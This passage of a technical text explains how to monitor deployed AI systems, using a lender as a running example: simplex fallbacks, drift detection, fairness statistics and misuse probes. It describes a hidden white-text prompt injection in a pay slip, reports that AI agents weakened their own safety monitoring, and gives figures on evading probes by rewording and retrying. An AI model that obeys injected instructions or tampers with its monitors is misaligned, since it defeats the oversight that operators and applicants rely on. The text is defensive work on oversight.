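Independence costs money, so it helps to estimate its benefit. Suppose the lender runs two monitors and each misses 10% of real breaches. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same breach 1% of the time. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared data feed, both miss about 5% of breaches. The lender can reduce these shared misses by giving the second monitor a different data source, but not by moving it to another server. The lender could sensibly run a cheap monitor in the application to count every decision, and a small separate service to re-check a sample against the credit bureau's records.

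### The simplex arrangement

Engineers who build aircraft and other hazardous machines often have to use a component that is too complex to verify. The simplex arrangement lets them do so by adding two simpler parts, a controller they can verify and a decision module that switches control to it when the complex component is about to cause harm.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. The wrapper also runs a timer and checks that the output is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the fast program takes too long or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the list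 instead, so the result is always correct whatever the fast program does.

Nobody can check a steering command in the same way, because there is no list of correct commands. The decision module asks instead whether the simple controller could still bring the vehicle to safety after the command. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car heading for a wall. The car has not crashed yet, but it is safe only if it can still stop. With speed *v*, maximum braking *a* and distance *d* to the wall, that means

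*v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *d*.

At 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. If the module checks twice a second, the car can travel another 10 metres between checks, so the module has to brake at 35 metres. A slower monitor needs a larger margin, so it interferes more often.

Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its main flight-control software was new and sophisticated, and its backup used control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

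Later designs relax parts of the scheme. In the traditional version, once the simple controller takes over, it keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the complex controller while the simple one is in charge, then hands control back. Handing it back too soon can make a system switch back and forth between the two, so Hobbs and colleagues describe designs that wait for a release condition, such as an operator's approval. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof that the backup is safe with checks while the system runs. For AI agents, *GURU* (2026) puts a rules engine between the agents and verified software. Zheng and colleagues describe the principle as separating capability from authority, meaning that the AI model can propose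 anything but may act only while the monitored conditions hold.

### When there is no safe fallback

Simplex needs a safe state to retreat to, such as a standstill for a car. An aeroplane has to keep moving, but it can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit, as Hobbs and colleagues note.

Even a vehicle's fallback action can be the wrong one. The Cruise car stopped after running over the woman, but about a twentieth of a second later it started to pull over, because its software had classified the crash as a side impact and the design called for a "minimal risk condition" away from traffic. Pulling over was safe only if that classification was right, while staying put would have been safe whatever had happened. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an override from the remote staff. It might have dragged her up to 100 feet if the software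 had not halted it when a wheel began to slip against her body. The wheel-slip check was crude and had no information about a pedestrian, but it did not depend on the perception software that had lost track of her.

The lender has no equivalent to stopping the car. Declining everyone would bring the approval gap to zero, but it would also deny loans to the 1,900 people in group B whom the model approves each month. An engineer could verify a simple, transparent rule in an afternoon, but such a rule could widen the gap. For example, if the lender approved everyone with a long credit history and nobody else, it would approve 90% of group A and 50% of group B, a gap of 40 points instead of 14.

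Human review is the most reasonable fallback, but it has limited capacity. With 4,000 applicants a month in each group, the model declines about 1,680 people with short histories. A reviewer who handles 20 cases a day completes about 420 a month, so the lender needs four reviewers ready before the alarm goes off. Reviewers may also share the model's biases, since it was trained on decisions and records that people like them produced.

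Another reason Simplex fails here is that its decision module has to reject individual actions, while the 14-point gap exists only across many loan decisions. Fairness enforcers avoid this problem by adjusting decisions over a period. The harm the lender causes builds up over weeks, though, so there is time to consult people, unlike when a car is about to hit a wall.

Language models fall somewhere in between. A chat model can refuse, which is harmless for most requests but not when someone needs to know what to do about an overdose. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave half of them in each system. In such cases, the engineer has to create a safe fallback in advance, for example by dividing the job into steps that the software can undo.

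### Responses in order of force

American F-16 fighters carry a system called Auto GCAS that prevents crashes into the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a dive. A recorded voice called out "altitude" just above 11,000 feet, and at around 8,000 feet it told the pilot to pull up. He was unconscious and did not respond, so the software rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

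Most monitors can use a similar series of responses.

| Response | When it is justified | Harm if it is a mistake | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Someone may later need to reconstruct the event | Stored private data that can leak | Record every decision with its group and model version |
| Warn | The evidence points to a breach and somebody has time to act | Wasted time; staff who learn to ignore warnings | Message the head of credit risk when the gap passes 10 points |
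| Ask a person | The case is unclear, and the person has the facts and the time to judge it | Delay; reviewers who approve whatever they receive | Send declined applicants with short histories to a reviewer |
| Restrict functions | The trouble is confined to one part and the rest can run without it | People lose a service that was working | Suspend automatic declines in the new region |
| Override a decision | The monitor judges this kind of decision better than the system, and no person could act in time | A right decision becomes a wrong one | Cancel a loan offer above the legal interest limit |
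| Stop | The harm is serious and continuing, weaker responses cannot contain it, and the stopped state is safe | Everyone loses the service, including those it treated well | Shut down lending after someone tampers with the model |

The lender should choose the weakest of these responses that can take effect before the harm becomes hard to reverse. It does not have to try them in order. Cruise staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Requiring a system to ask a person does not help if the system carries on while it waits for the answer. Zheng and colleagues suggest matching the response to the extent of the problem, by blocking a single action when only that action breaks a rule and transferring control when the assumptions behind the whole system no longer hold.

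If a monitor intervenes unnecessarily, people may switch it off and lose its protection. The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, ranked their requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", and then "prevent collisions". One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out what counts as unnecessary, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to decide that the software should step in only with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Being able to turn the system off also made pilots trust it more.

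Lift doors need the opposite balance. Hobbs and colleagues accept more false alarms there because a door that closes on somebody causes an injury, while one that reopens for no reason is only a nuisance. The choice of alarm level depends on consequences like these. At the lender, a shutdown needs much stronger evidence than a warning, because an unnecessary warning wastes an hour of someone's time and an unnecessary shutdown leaves thousands of people without a loan decision.

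### What the pattern catalogues recommend

Software engineers collect reusable solutions to common problems, which they call design patterns, and several catalogues now cover responsible AI. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, give the reason for including monitors: nobody can completely specify in advance what an AI system should and should not do, so some checking has to continue after release. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible-AI-by-Design*, describe several patterns that bear on placement and response:

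- A *continuous ethical validator* checks the system's outcomes against ethical requirements on a schedule and sends an alert when they fail.
- A *mode switcher* lets people turn the AI component off, override it, return to an earlier state, or treat its decisions as suggestions.
- A *multi-model decision-maker* runs different models on the same case and can accept a result only if they agree.
- *Homogeneous redundancy* runs several identical components and compares their outputs.
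- An *ethical sandbox* runs the AI component in an environment with no access to the rest of the system.

Lu and colleagues also note that redundancy makes the system slower and more expensive to run, and that the validator may not suit every ethical risk. Lu also led the larger *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), which adds patterns for management and development. *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023) reports that the catalogue had reached 63 patterns, 22 of them product features.

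Identical redundant components protect against a broken part or an attack on one copy, but they share every design flaw, so comparing them won't reveal those flaws. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where faults common to every copy are the main worry about simultaneous failure and varied designs are the established defence. Two copies of the lender's model would agree on every applicant, but their agreement would not show that either was right. Two different models would be a better check, but if both learned from the same repayment records, they would share whatever is wrong with those records. Disagreement between the models is more useful than agreement because it identifies applicants whose cases a person should review.

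The evidence behind all these recommendations is thin. In *Designing Secure AI-based Systems*, Schneider, Saha and colleagues (2024) searched for advice on secure AI architecture and derived 16 guidelines, including a mode switcher, continuous checks of outputs and a comparison of redundant components. Only three of 1,161 articles qualified, and all three were reviews of other people's work. Just one guideline, to provide enough computing power, appeared in more than one of them. One of the three was the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* itself, so the overlap between the guidelines and the catalogue is not independent support. The researchers also examined 42 documents from bodies that practitioners consult, such as NIST and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and found no architectural guidance.

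More recent work has not filled the gap. Naveed and colleagues counted 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or in controlled conditions, and nine evaluate monitoring in live use. A lender that adopts these patterns therefore relies mainly on engineering argument. The argument for separating the monitor from the system is strong, and decades of aviation practice support it. The case for an ethical validator is weaker because many ethical requirements are too vague to check.

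### Keeping the monitor out of reach

Sha requires that faults in the complex component of any simplex design be unable to corrupt the simple component or the software that switches between them. The same condition applies to any monitor. If the loan system can change the monitor, the fault that widens the gap can also suppress the alarm, so a month without alarms is only weak evidence that the gap has not widened.

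An engineer has to protect the monitor's code, its limits, its incoming data and the route by which its alarms reach people. Ordinary accidents can damage any of these. A nightly clean-up job might delete the launch figures that the monitor uses for comparison, or a new spam filter might discard its messages. Systems that learn from feedback add another risk. If alarms count against such a system and it can raise the limit from 10 points to 20, training can reward that change just as it would reward fairer decisions. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that AI agents doing routine work had weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

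The basic remedy is separate permissions. The loan system's account should be able to send records to the monitor but not alter or delete them, and it should have no access to the monitor's code, limits or alert settings. Any AI agent that maintains the loan software needs the same restriction, because it could otherwise use its maintenance account to make changes that the loan system's account does not allow. People need some separation too. The lender's security requirement allows only the credit-risk team to change the model or the monitor's limits, which gives one team control of both. Requiring a second signature from outside the team would fix this.

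Permissions do not help if the monitor breaks. A fairness monitor may have nothing to report for a year, and no one can tell from its silence whether the lender is fair or the monitor has stopped working. So engineers have the monitor send a heartbeat, a short signal at regular intervals that shows it is still running. The lender's monitor could send one every minute to a receiver on another machine, and the receiver could call the engineer on duty after three missed signals. The receiver needs its own route for that call, because the failure that stopped the monitor may also have blocked the monitor's usual route for alerts.

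A heartbeat shows that a program is running, but not that it is doing its job. Hobbs and colleagues recommend also checking that incoming data fall within a reasonable range. The lender can include in each heartbeat the number of decisions the monitor has counted, and compare it with the number of letters the mailing system has sent. If 8,000 letters have gone out and the monitor has counted 6,500 decisions, it has missed almost a fifth of them. Every week, engineers can also feed the monitor a made-up batch of decisions with a 14-point gap, marked so that it stays out of the real figures, and confirm that an alarm arrives.

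The lender also has to decide beforehand what happens while the monitor is down. Auto GCAS does not act when a system it relies on has failed, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. An enforcer with bad data should likewise stop enforcing and alert a person. If the monitor for the lender's monthly gap is down, lending can continue for a few days as long as the software keeps recording decisions for a later check. Changes to the model should wait until the security monitor is back, since a single unauthorised change could do damage at once.

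Hobbs and colleagues ask who checks the checker. Giving every monitor its own monitor would create an endless chain, so engineers try to end it with a component simple enough to verify completely, such as a receiver that only counts the minutes since the last signal. Each added part can also fail, and gives attackers another way in. For example, someone who can send false group data to a monitor with the power to stop lending can close the lender for a day. The lender's monitor should therefore have only the powers its responses need. It may suspend automatic declines in one region, but a person has to approve anything stronger.

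## Watching for attacks and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose three things go wrong at the lender in one week. A courier who earns money through four phone apps applies for a loan, and nobody in the training data had an income like that. A broker who has worked out which figures the model scores highly adjusts a client's application to match them. A loan officer with a valid password looks up a neighbour's debts.

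Each of these cases needs a different monitor. The courier's application is unlike the training data, so a monitor can find it by measuring how much it differs from earlier applications. The broker made the second application look ordinary, so the monitor needs a fact from outside the form, such as the employer's payroll record. The officer's request is also ordinary, and the officer has permission to make it. It is suspicious only in context, because the neighbour had not applied for a loan.

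Inputs crafted for an attack can be very close to normal ones. Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, describes how a small piece of black tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign can make a car's software read the limit as 85. The tape would barely change any measure of how unusual the picture is.

### Scoring a single input

A common way to measure unfamiliarity is the Mahalanobis distance. The lender would calculate it as follows.

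1. Turn each launch application into a list of numbers, such as income and loan amount.
2. Compute the average list, *μ*, and the covariance matrix, *S*, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together.
3. For a new application *x*, compute *D* = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)).
4. Flag the application if *D* is above a cut-off that only 2% of launch applications exceeded.

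Suppose people with higher incomes tend to ask for larger loans, with a correlation of 0.8. One applicant's income and loan amount are both two standard deviations above average, which gives a distance of 2.1. Another applicant asks for the same loan with an income two standard deviations below average, which gives a distance of 6.3. If both numbers follow a bell curve, 2% of applicants lie beyond 2.8, so a monitor with that threshold flags only the second applicant. Checking each number separately would have treated the two applicants alike.

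The Mahalanobis distance assumes that familiar data form one roughly oval cloud. If the lender's customers are mostly young workers and pensioners, the average falls between the two groups, where there are few customers. A density score handles this better because it measures how many training examples lie near the new one. But *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of such detectors, notes that density estimates get worse as the number of features grows.

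For images and text, engineers usually compute the distance on features extracted by a neural network, and the results depend heavily on which network they use. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) tried to flag CT scans that showed the body from the wrong angle. They caught 1.4% of them using features from a network trained without labels, and 98% using features from a network trained on labelled examples of right and wrong angles. The second method requires engineers to know in advance what will go wrong. In another test, however, a network trained only to tell healthy chest X-rays from abnormal ones also caught 98% of images that weren't chest X-rays.

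Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better features will not fully solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score ranked a dog as less familiar than a known image only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it had not learned the features that separate them. A model's confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether an input is unfamiliar, because it can be low for a familiar borderline case and high for a kind of input that was not in the training data.

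### Spotting a change in the stream

The cut-off is designed to flag 2% of applications, so one flagged application does not show that anything has changed. The lender can count the flags in each window of 500 applications. If nothing has changed, it should expect 500 × 0.02 = 10 flags, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3.1. A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations above the expected number. That is 19.4 here, so the lender would raise an alarm at 20 flags. About 0.3% of windows would have 20 or more flags even if nothing had changed. The lender fills 16 windows a month, so it would get a false alarm roughly once every 20 months.

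This calculation assumes that applications are independent and that the normal rate is 2%. If a broker sends in 30 similar applications from one unusual employer, those applications alone could set off the alarm. The 2% is also an estimate, and if the true rate were 2.5%, false alarms would come about nine times as often.

The count also misses changes in the mix of familiar applicants. Short credit histories were common enough at launch that few of them would be flagged, so the lender could receive twice as many without an alarm. A two-sample test can detect this increase because it compares the whole window with a sample of launch data. For each possible length of credit history, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test computes the share of people in each sample whose history is that long or shorter. Its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. With 500 new applications and 5,000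 from launch, chance alone produces a difference above about 6.4 percentage points only 5% of the time. With equal numbers from groups A and B, 15% of applicants had short histories at launch and 30% did after the new region opened. That 15-point difference would very probably have set off an alarm in the first full window.

But if the lender tests 20 fields this way, it should expect about one false alarm per window, so it needs a stricter limit for each field. Testing the same field repeatedly causes a similar problem. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a monitor for a model's stated probabilities whose false-alarm guarantee still holds when checks are repeated.

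Small changes are hard to detect with any of these tests. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which tested four sizes of shift, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected 30% of the smallest shifts, after about seven days on average, and 90% of the largest, after two days. Maximum mean discrepancy, which can compare many fields at once, detected no shifts of any size.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, finds small lasting changes by adding up evidence from one window to the next. After each window, the monitor updates a running total:

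*Sᵢ* = max(0, *Sᵢ*₋₁ + *xᵢ* − *μ* − *k*).

Here *xᵢ* is the number of flags in the window, *μ* is the expected 10, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation (about 1.6). The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold, often four standard deviations (about 12.5). Suppose four windows have 14, 16, 13 and 17 flags. None reaches 20, but the total rises to 2.4, 6.8, 8.2 and then 13.6, which sets off the alarm in the fourth window.

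Zamzmi and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated clinic that processed 100 CT scans a day. After a month, they raised the share of wrong-angle scans from 0–1% to 3–5%. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days later. A three-standard-deviation chart of daily averages took about a week to do so, then went back inside its limits despite the change. CUSUM was less reliable in a test with a subtler change, in which they mixed children's chest X-rays into a stream of adult ones. It gave several false alarms before the change began.

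### When the inputs change and the model still works

All these tests measure whether the inputs have changed, but the lender mainly wants to know whether the decisions have got worse. Teams use changes in inputs as a stand-in because the correct answers are often unavailable while the system runs (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*).

An experiment on aircraft landing software shows that this can be a poor substitute. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors for a model that finds the runway in a camera image. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the planned approach. The second compared simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third compared the model's internal features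 with those from its past correct detections.

On 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways, the model was wrong 20% of the time. The three monitors together caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected images that the model had read correctly, which made up 31% of the total. When the researchers added slight noise to the images, the model's error rate rose to 32%. The image monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting nearly every image, including the 68% that the model had read correctly. The internal-feature monitor rejected far fewer good images but caught only about one error in eight. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many good inputs for use in safety-critical systems.

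The lender can reduce this problem by testing for harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the model's average error has risen too far above its normal level, rather than whether the inputs have changed. Repayment takes months to observe, so the lender would have to use early signs such as missed first payments. *DriftGuard* (2026), which covers toxic-comment filters, combines a general test for drift with separate signals for harmful content. The lender could similarly watch applicants near the approval threshold most closely, since small errors there change decisions.

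Input tests can also miss a real change. If applicants look the same as before but default more often, for example after a large employer closes, none of the tests would raise an alarm.

### Rules that outputs must satisfy

A model assertion is a rule that a model's output must satisfy, alone or in combination with the input. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and gave the example of an alarm that goes off when an object in a video rapidly changes from one type to another. Such rules can catch errors that the model makes with high confidence, which a monitor based on the model's uncertainty would miss. Many assertions are very simple. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes teams that check whether a customer's age is between 0 and 120. Developers of language-model products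 also use assertions heavily. *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,623 criteria for 2,087 prompts, about six per prompt.

The lender might write these:

- The approved amount never exceeds the amount requested.
- Raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, never turns an approval into a decline.
- The lender approves between 40% and 70% of applicants each day.

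A recent experiment suggests that people should first write crude rules about results, like the last one. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs for five tasks, along with checks meant to detect when the programs' assumptions stopped holding. The researchers then changed the environment and counted a failure whenever a program lost more than half of its performance. The checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed 52% of failures in a submarine game, 55% in another arcade game, 64% in managing a simulated online service and 89% in compiling daily reports. In the fifth task, a survival game, they caught all eight failures.

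The submarine game shows why the checks missed failures. The player has to rescue divers, and one check tested whether reaching a diver added one to the number on board. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached any, so the check never ran and rescues fell to zero without an alarm. The researchers also tested a one-line rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number. In the three tested tasks where the checks had done badly, this rule missed only 7% to 9% of failures. A more general monitor, which learned the normal range of many statistics, missed at most 18% in those tasks, but it also raised alarms in more than half of the changed settings where the program still worked.

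The instructions also mattered. When Cao and colleagues told Codex that only a broken check would call it back to make repairs, its misses fell from 69% to 6% in the submarine game and from 95% to 0% in the reporting task. Three open models given the same explanation in the reporting task still missed 84% to 100%. The experiment tested checks on ordinary programs, but checks on a trained model's predictions probably have the same weakness. For example, if the lender's model stopped approving anyone, the rule about approved amounts would never fail.

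In the reporting task, the programs couldn't tell whether their reports were correct, much as the lender can't tell right away who will repay. The better checks compared answers from independent requests to the same service. But agreement is only partial evidence. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests whether a driving model's planned path matches its stated reasoning. Nine of 100 plans in one test set were unsafe. Two of those matched the reasoning, so even a perfect consistency check would have passed them.

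### Detecting misuse of a language model

A person who uses a language model to plan a cyberattack may have a valid account and write normal sentences, so checking for unfamiliar inputs is of little help. The monitor has to assess what the person is trying to do.

One option is to use classifiers. An input classifier checks each request before the model answers, so it can stop a harmful request early, but without showing whether the model would have refused it anyway. An output classifier checks what the model actually produced, but it has to hold text back from the user during the check. For an agent, the output classifier also has to check the commands that the agent sends to other software.

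The alternative is a probe, which reads the model's activations instead of its text. Alfano and colleagues trained one to detect cyber misuse. They split 52,387 conversations into more than a million labelled chunks, each containing a single request, action or explanation. The probe gives a score after every token (a word or part of a word) and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so a command to delete files can score differently depending on what came before it.

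The probe was tested on 6,282 other conversations, with the alarm level set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate set. It caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text. Another language model labelled the chunks, using several calls to judge each one, so the 93.1% measures agreement with that model and would not reveal its consistent mistakes.

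The text classifiers raised fewer false alarms than the probe on isolated requests. At a stricter setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless security questions. Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%. For every million such harmless questions, the probe would raise 20,000 false alarms and Kimi K3 would raise 1,300.

The two methods can also be combined. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When the language model handled 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since used probes like these in its public Gemini service.

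Engineers also have to decide whether to hold the answer until the probe finishes, and *Undercurrent* allows either option. If they hold it, they have to choose in advance whether the software will release or block the answer when the probe takes too long.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Suppose the lender uses a language-model agent to read pay slips, and an applicant uploads a file containing an instruction to record the income as verified, written in white text on a white background. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the model will read. It can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and may not distinguish between them.

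A misuse monitor that judges the user's request will probably miss this attack, because the request (to read a pay slip) came from an honest employee. One remedy is to scan the material before the agent reads it. A classifier can look for text that gives orders to an AI system, and a simpler program can find hidden text, such as white text, by comparing the text stored in the file with the text visible on the page. But the classifier may flag ordinary instructions, such as "return this form by Friday", and miss an order worded as a statement of fact.

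Another remedy is to compare the agent's next action with its task. The employee asked the agent to read a pay slip, so an attempt to change the verification status is suspicious whatever the file contains. Engineers can write this check as a fixed rule. *AgentSpec* (2025) provides a language for such rules, each with a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment above a set amount, the software asks the user to confirm it. The lender's rule could be that only the payroll service can mark an income as verified. This is likely to be more dependable than scanning because it doesn't depend on recognising the hidden text. But the rules cover only the actions that someone thought to list, and an injected instruction could still make the agent misreport the income figure.

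Good results on misuse do not show that a monitor can detect injections. Alfano and colleagues generated conversations with an automated attacker that could insert instructions into an agent's tool results, but they measured how well the probe detected harmful requests and harmful assistance, not how often it detected the inserted instructions themselves.

### Attackers who try again

Engineers tune a detector on the attacks they know about, and even a simple new attack can get past it. In the Gemini experiments, one probe trained on short prompts missed 10% of attacks in other short prompts and 88% of attacks in very long ones. Training on long prompts cut the second figure to about 1% but cost 22 times as much. A redesigned probe missed 3% without any long training examples, but this fixed only one weakness that the researchers had thought to test.

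Rewording is harder to defend against. The researchers' chosen probe missed 9% of attacks written as short, plain prompts, but 42% when a language model rewrote them as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 9% of the plain versions and 21% of the stories.

Attackers can also keep trying. If a monitor misses 10% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Alfano and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replayed recorded attacks that had beaten the model's own safeguards. The probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%, but for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours the attacks targeted, at least one successful attempt still got past it. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe. A real attacker would see which attempts the service blocked and could change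 the wording.

For this reason, operators should count flagged attempts by account instead of judging each one alone. The same applies to the broker, who might submit one client's application six times with slightly different incomes, a pattern that is visible only when the forms are viewed together. The lender cannot hide its reasons for declining people, because honest applicants need them to contest a decision. It should therefore expect brokers to learn from those reasons, and check stated incomes against payroll records.

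## Watching for unfair treatment of groups

The lender's 14-point gap exists only across thousands of decisions, so a monitor has to estimate it from the whole sequence of decisions while new ones are still being made.

### Decisions as coin tosses

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, treat each decision as a coin toss in which heads means approval. Groups A and B have separate coins, and a coin's bias is its probability of heads. The approval gap is the difference between the two biases. A monitor receives the outcomes but not the biases, which can change between tosses, for example when the lender retrains its model or opens in a new region.

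"B's approval rate" could then mean any of three things:

- *Outcome fairness* uses the average of the outcomes so far, which is the share of B applicants whom the lender has actually approved.
- *Bias fairness* uses the average of the biases so far, which is the same share with luck taken out.
- *Current fairness* uses only the bias of the latest coin.

The average gap since launch can differ a lot from the current gap. Suppose the lender approves 58% of B applicants for ten months and 47.5% for the next two, with equal numbers applying each month, while group A stays at 61.5%. The average gap over the year is about 5 points, but the current gap is 14. A dashboard that pools all decisions since launch would not show a gap above the 10-point limit until 17 months after the change. The lender's monthly window is a compromise that stays close to the current rate and still contains enough decisions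 to measure it.

A monitor can measure outcome fairness without statistical estimation by keeping an exact running average. To estimate a bias, it has to report an interval, and there are two standards for that interval's reliability. A *pointwise sound* monitor gives an interval at each moment that contains the true value with at least a stated probability, such as 95%. A *uniformly sound* monitor has a 95% chance that all the intervals it ever reports are right. The difference matters because a pointwise sound monitor that runs forever will almost surely report a wrong interval at some point.

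Neither kind can estimate the long-run approval rate if the coin may change in any way. A lender that has declined every B applicant so far may go on declining them forever, or it may approve all of them from the millionth applicant onwards. The two records would be identical until the millionth applicant, but the long-run rate would be 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. More data does not help, because the switch can always come after the last decision on record. The only safe interval is therefore 0% to 100%, which is useless. Anyone who says that a system is fair in the long run is assuming something about how it will change, and should state that assumption.

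### How many decisions a verdict needs

The simplest assumption is that each group's coin stays the same and that the tosses are independent. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the observed rate *r* can stray from the true rate *p* after *n* decisions:

P(|*r* − *p*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nε*²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to an accepted error probability *δ* gives the half-width of the interval:

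*ε* = √(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*n*)).

Suppose the lender wants to know the gap to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

1. The gap depends on two rates, so split the 5% error equally and allow each rate's interval a 2.5% chance of being wrong.
2. The two errors can add up, so allow each rate a half-width of 1.5 points.
3. Solve for *n*: ln(2/0.025) / (2 × 0.015²) = 4.38 / 0.00045, or about 9,700 decisions per group.

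That is enough for one look at the data. If the lender plans to look every day for a year and wants a 95% chance that all 365 intervals are right, it has to divide the remaining 5% among 730 intervals, because the chance that at least one of several things fails is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). The lender then needs about 22,800 decisions per group. This is only slightly more than double the number for one look because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of looks.

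A large bank that decides 600 applications a day from its smaller group would have to wait about 16 days if it planned a single look, and about 38 days if it planned 365 looks. The lender, with 4,000 B applicants a month, would wait nearly two and a half months in the first case and nearly six in the second.

These numbers are far above the 2,000 per group in the lender's requirement, which also gave a margin of about 3 points. The smaller number comes from the normal approximation, which uses the observed rates and works well for samples of this size. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any rate and any sample size but gives a wider interval.

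Part of that data requirement is avoidable. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) shows that joining separate intervals is never tighter than estimating the whole expression at once, and is much looser when the expression has many terms. For the gap, Hoeffding's inequality can be applied directly to the difference between the two averages. This needs *n* = ln(2/*δ*)/*ε*², or about 4,100 decisions per group for one look and 10,700 for 365 looks. With 4,000 decisions per group and a measured gap of 14 points, the joined intervals put the true gap between 9.3 and 18.7 points, so the lender may still be inside its limit. The direct calculation narrows the range to between 11 and 17 points, which confirms a breach.

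### Looking again and again

A team that ignores all this and runs a fresh test at the 5% level every day will get false alarms. If nothing is wrong and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Tests on overlapping windows reuse much of the same data, which lowers this chance but doesn't remove the problem.

The union bound fixes it for a planned number of looks. A uniformly sound monitor needs no plan, and the interval that Cano and colleagues give for a single fixed coin has half-width

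*ε* = √(1.1 × (2 ln(π ln *t* / √6) + ln(2/*δ*)) / *t*)

after *t* decisions. By this formula the lender would need about 47,000 decisions per group to know the gap to within 3 points, if it joined two such intervals. In return it could look after every decision for as long as it liked. Older methods gave each future moment its own small share of the error. Newer ones divide time into stretches, each longer than the last by a constant factor, and give each stretch a share, which wastes less because there are far fewer stretches than moments. For a lender that checks once a day, the 365-look plan is still cheaper. The stronger guarantee suits a system that might have to stop at any decision.

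None of these intervals is good at finding a small, lasting change. Narla proposes looking for one with the same kind of cumulative-sum chart that can track unfamiliar inputs. With 4,000 applicants per group, chance moves the lender's monthly gap by about 1.1 points (one standard deviation). If the gap settles at 5.5 points instead of the 3.5 measured at launch, a three-standard-deviation rule would usually miss the change, because it raises an alarm only above 6.8 points. A cumulative-sum chart with an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of four standard deviations would typically raise an alarm in the fourth month. The lender would still be within its limit and have time to find out what had changed.

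### When one decision affects the next

Independence is a strong assumption. In one of the coin model's examples, a process uses a coin that lands heads 90% of the time for a long stretch, then switches to one that lands heads 10% of the time. In the long run, half the tosses are heads. After the first stretch, a monitor that assumes a single fixed coin would report with high confidence that the long-run rate is close to 90%. A lender that approves loans freely when it has money and approves fewer when it runs short could produce a similar record.

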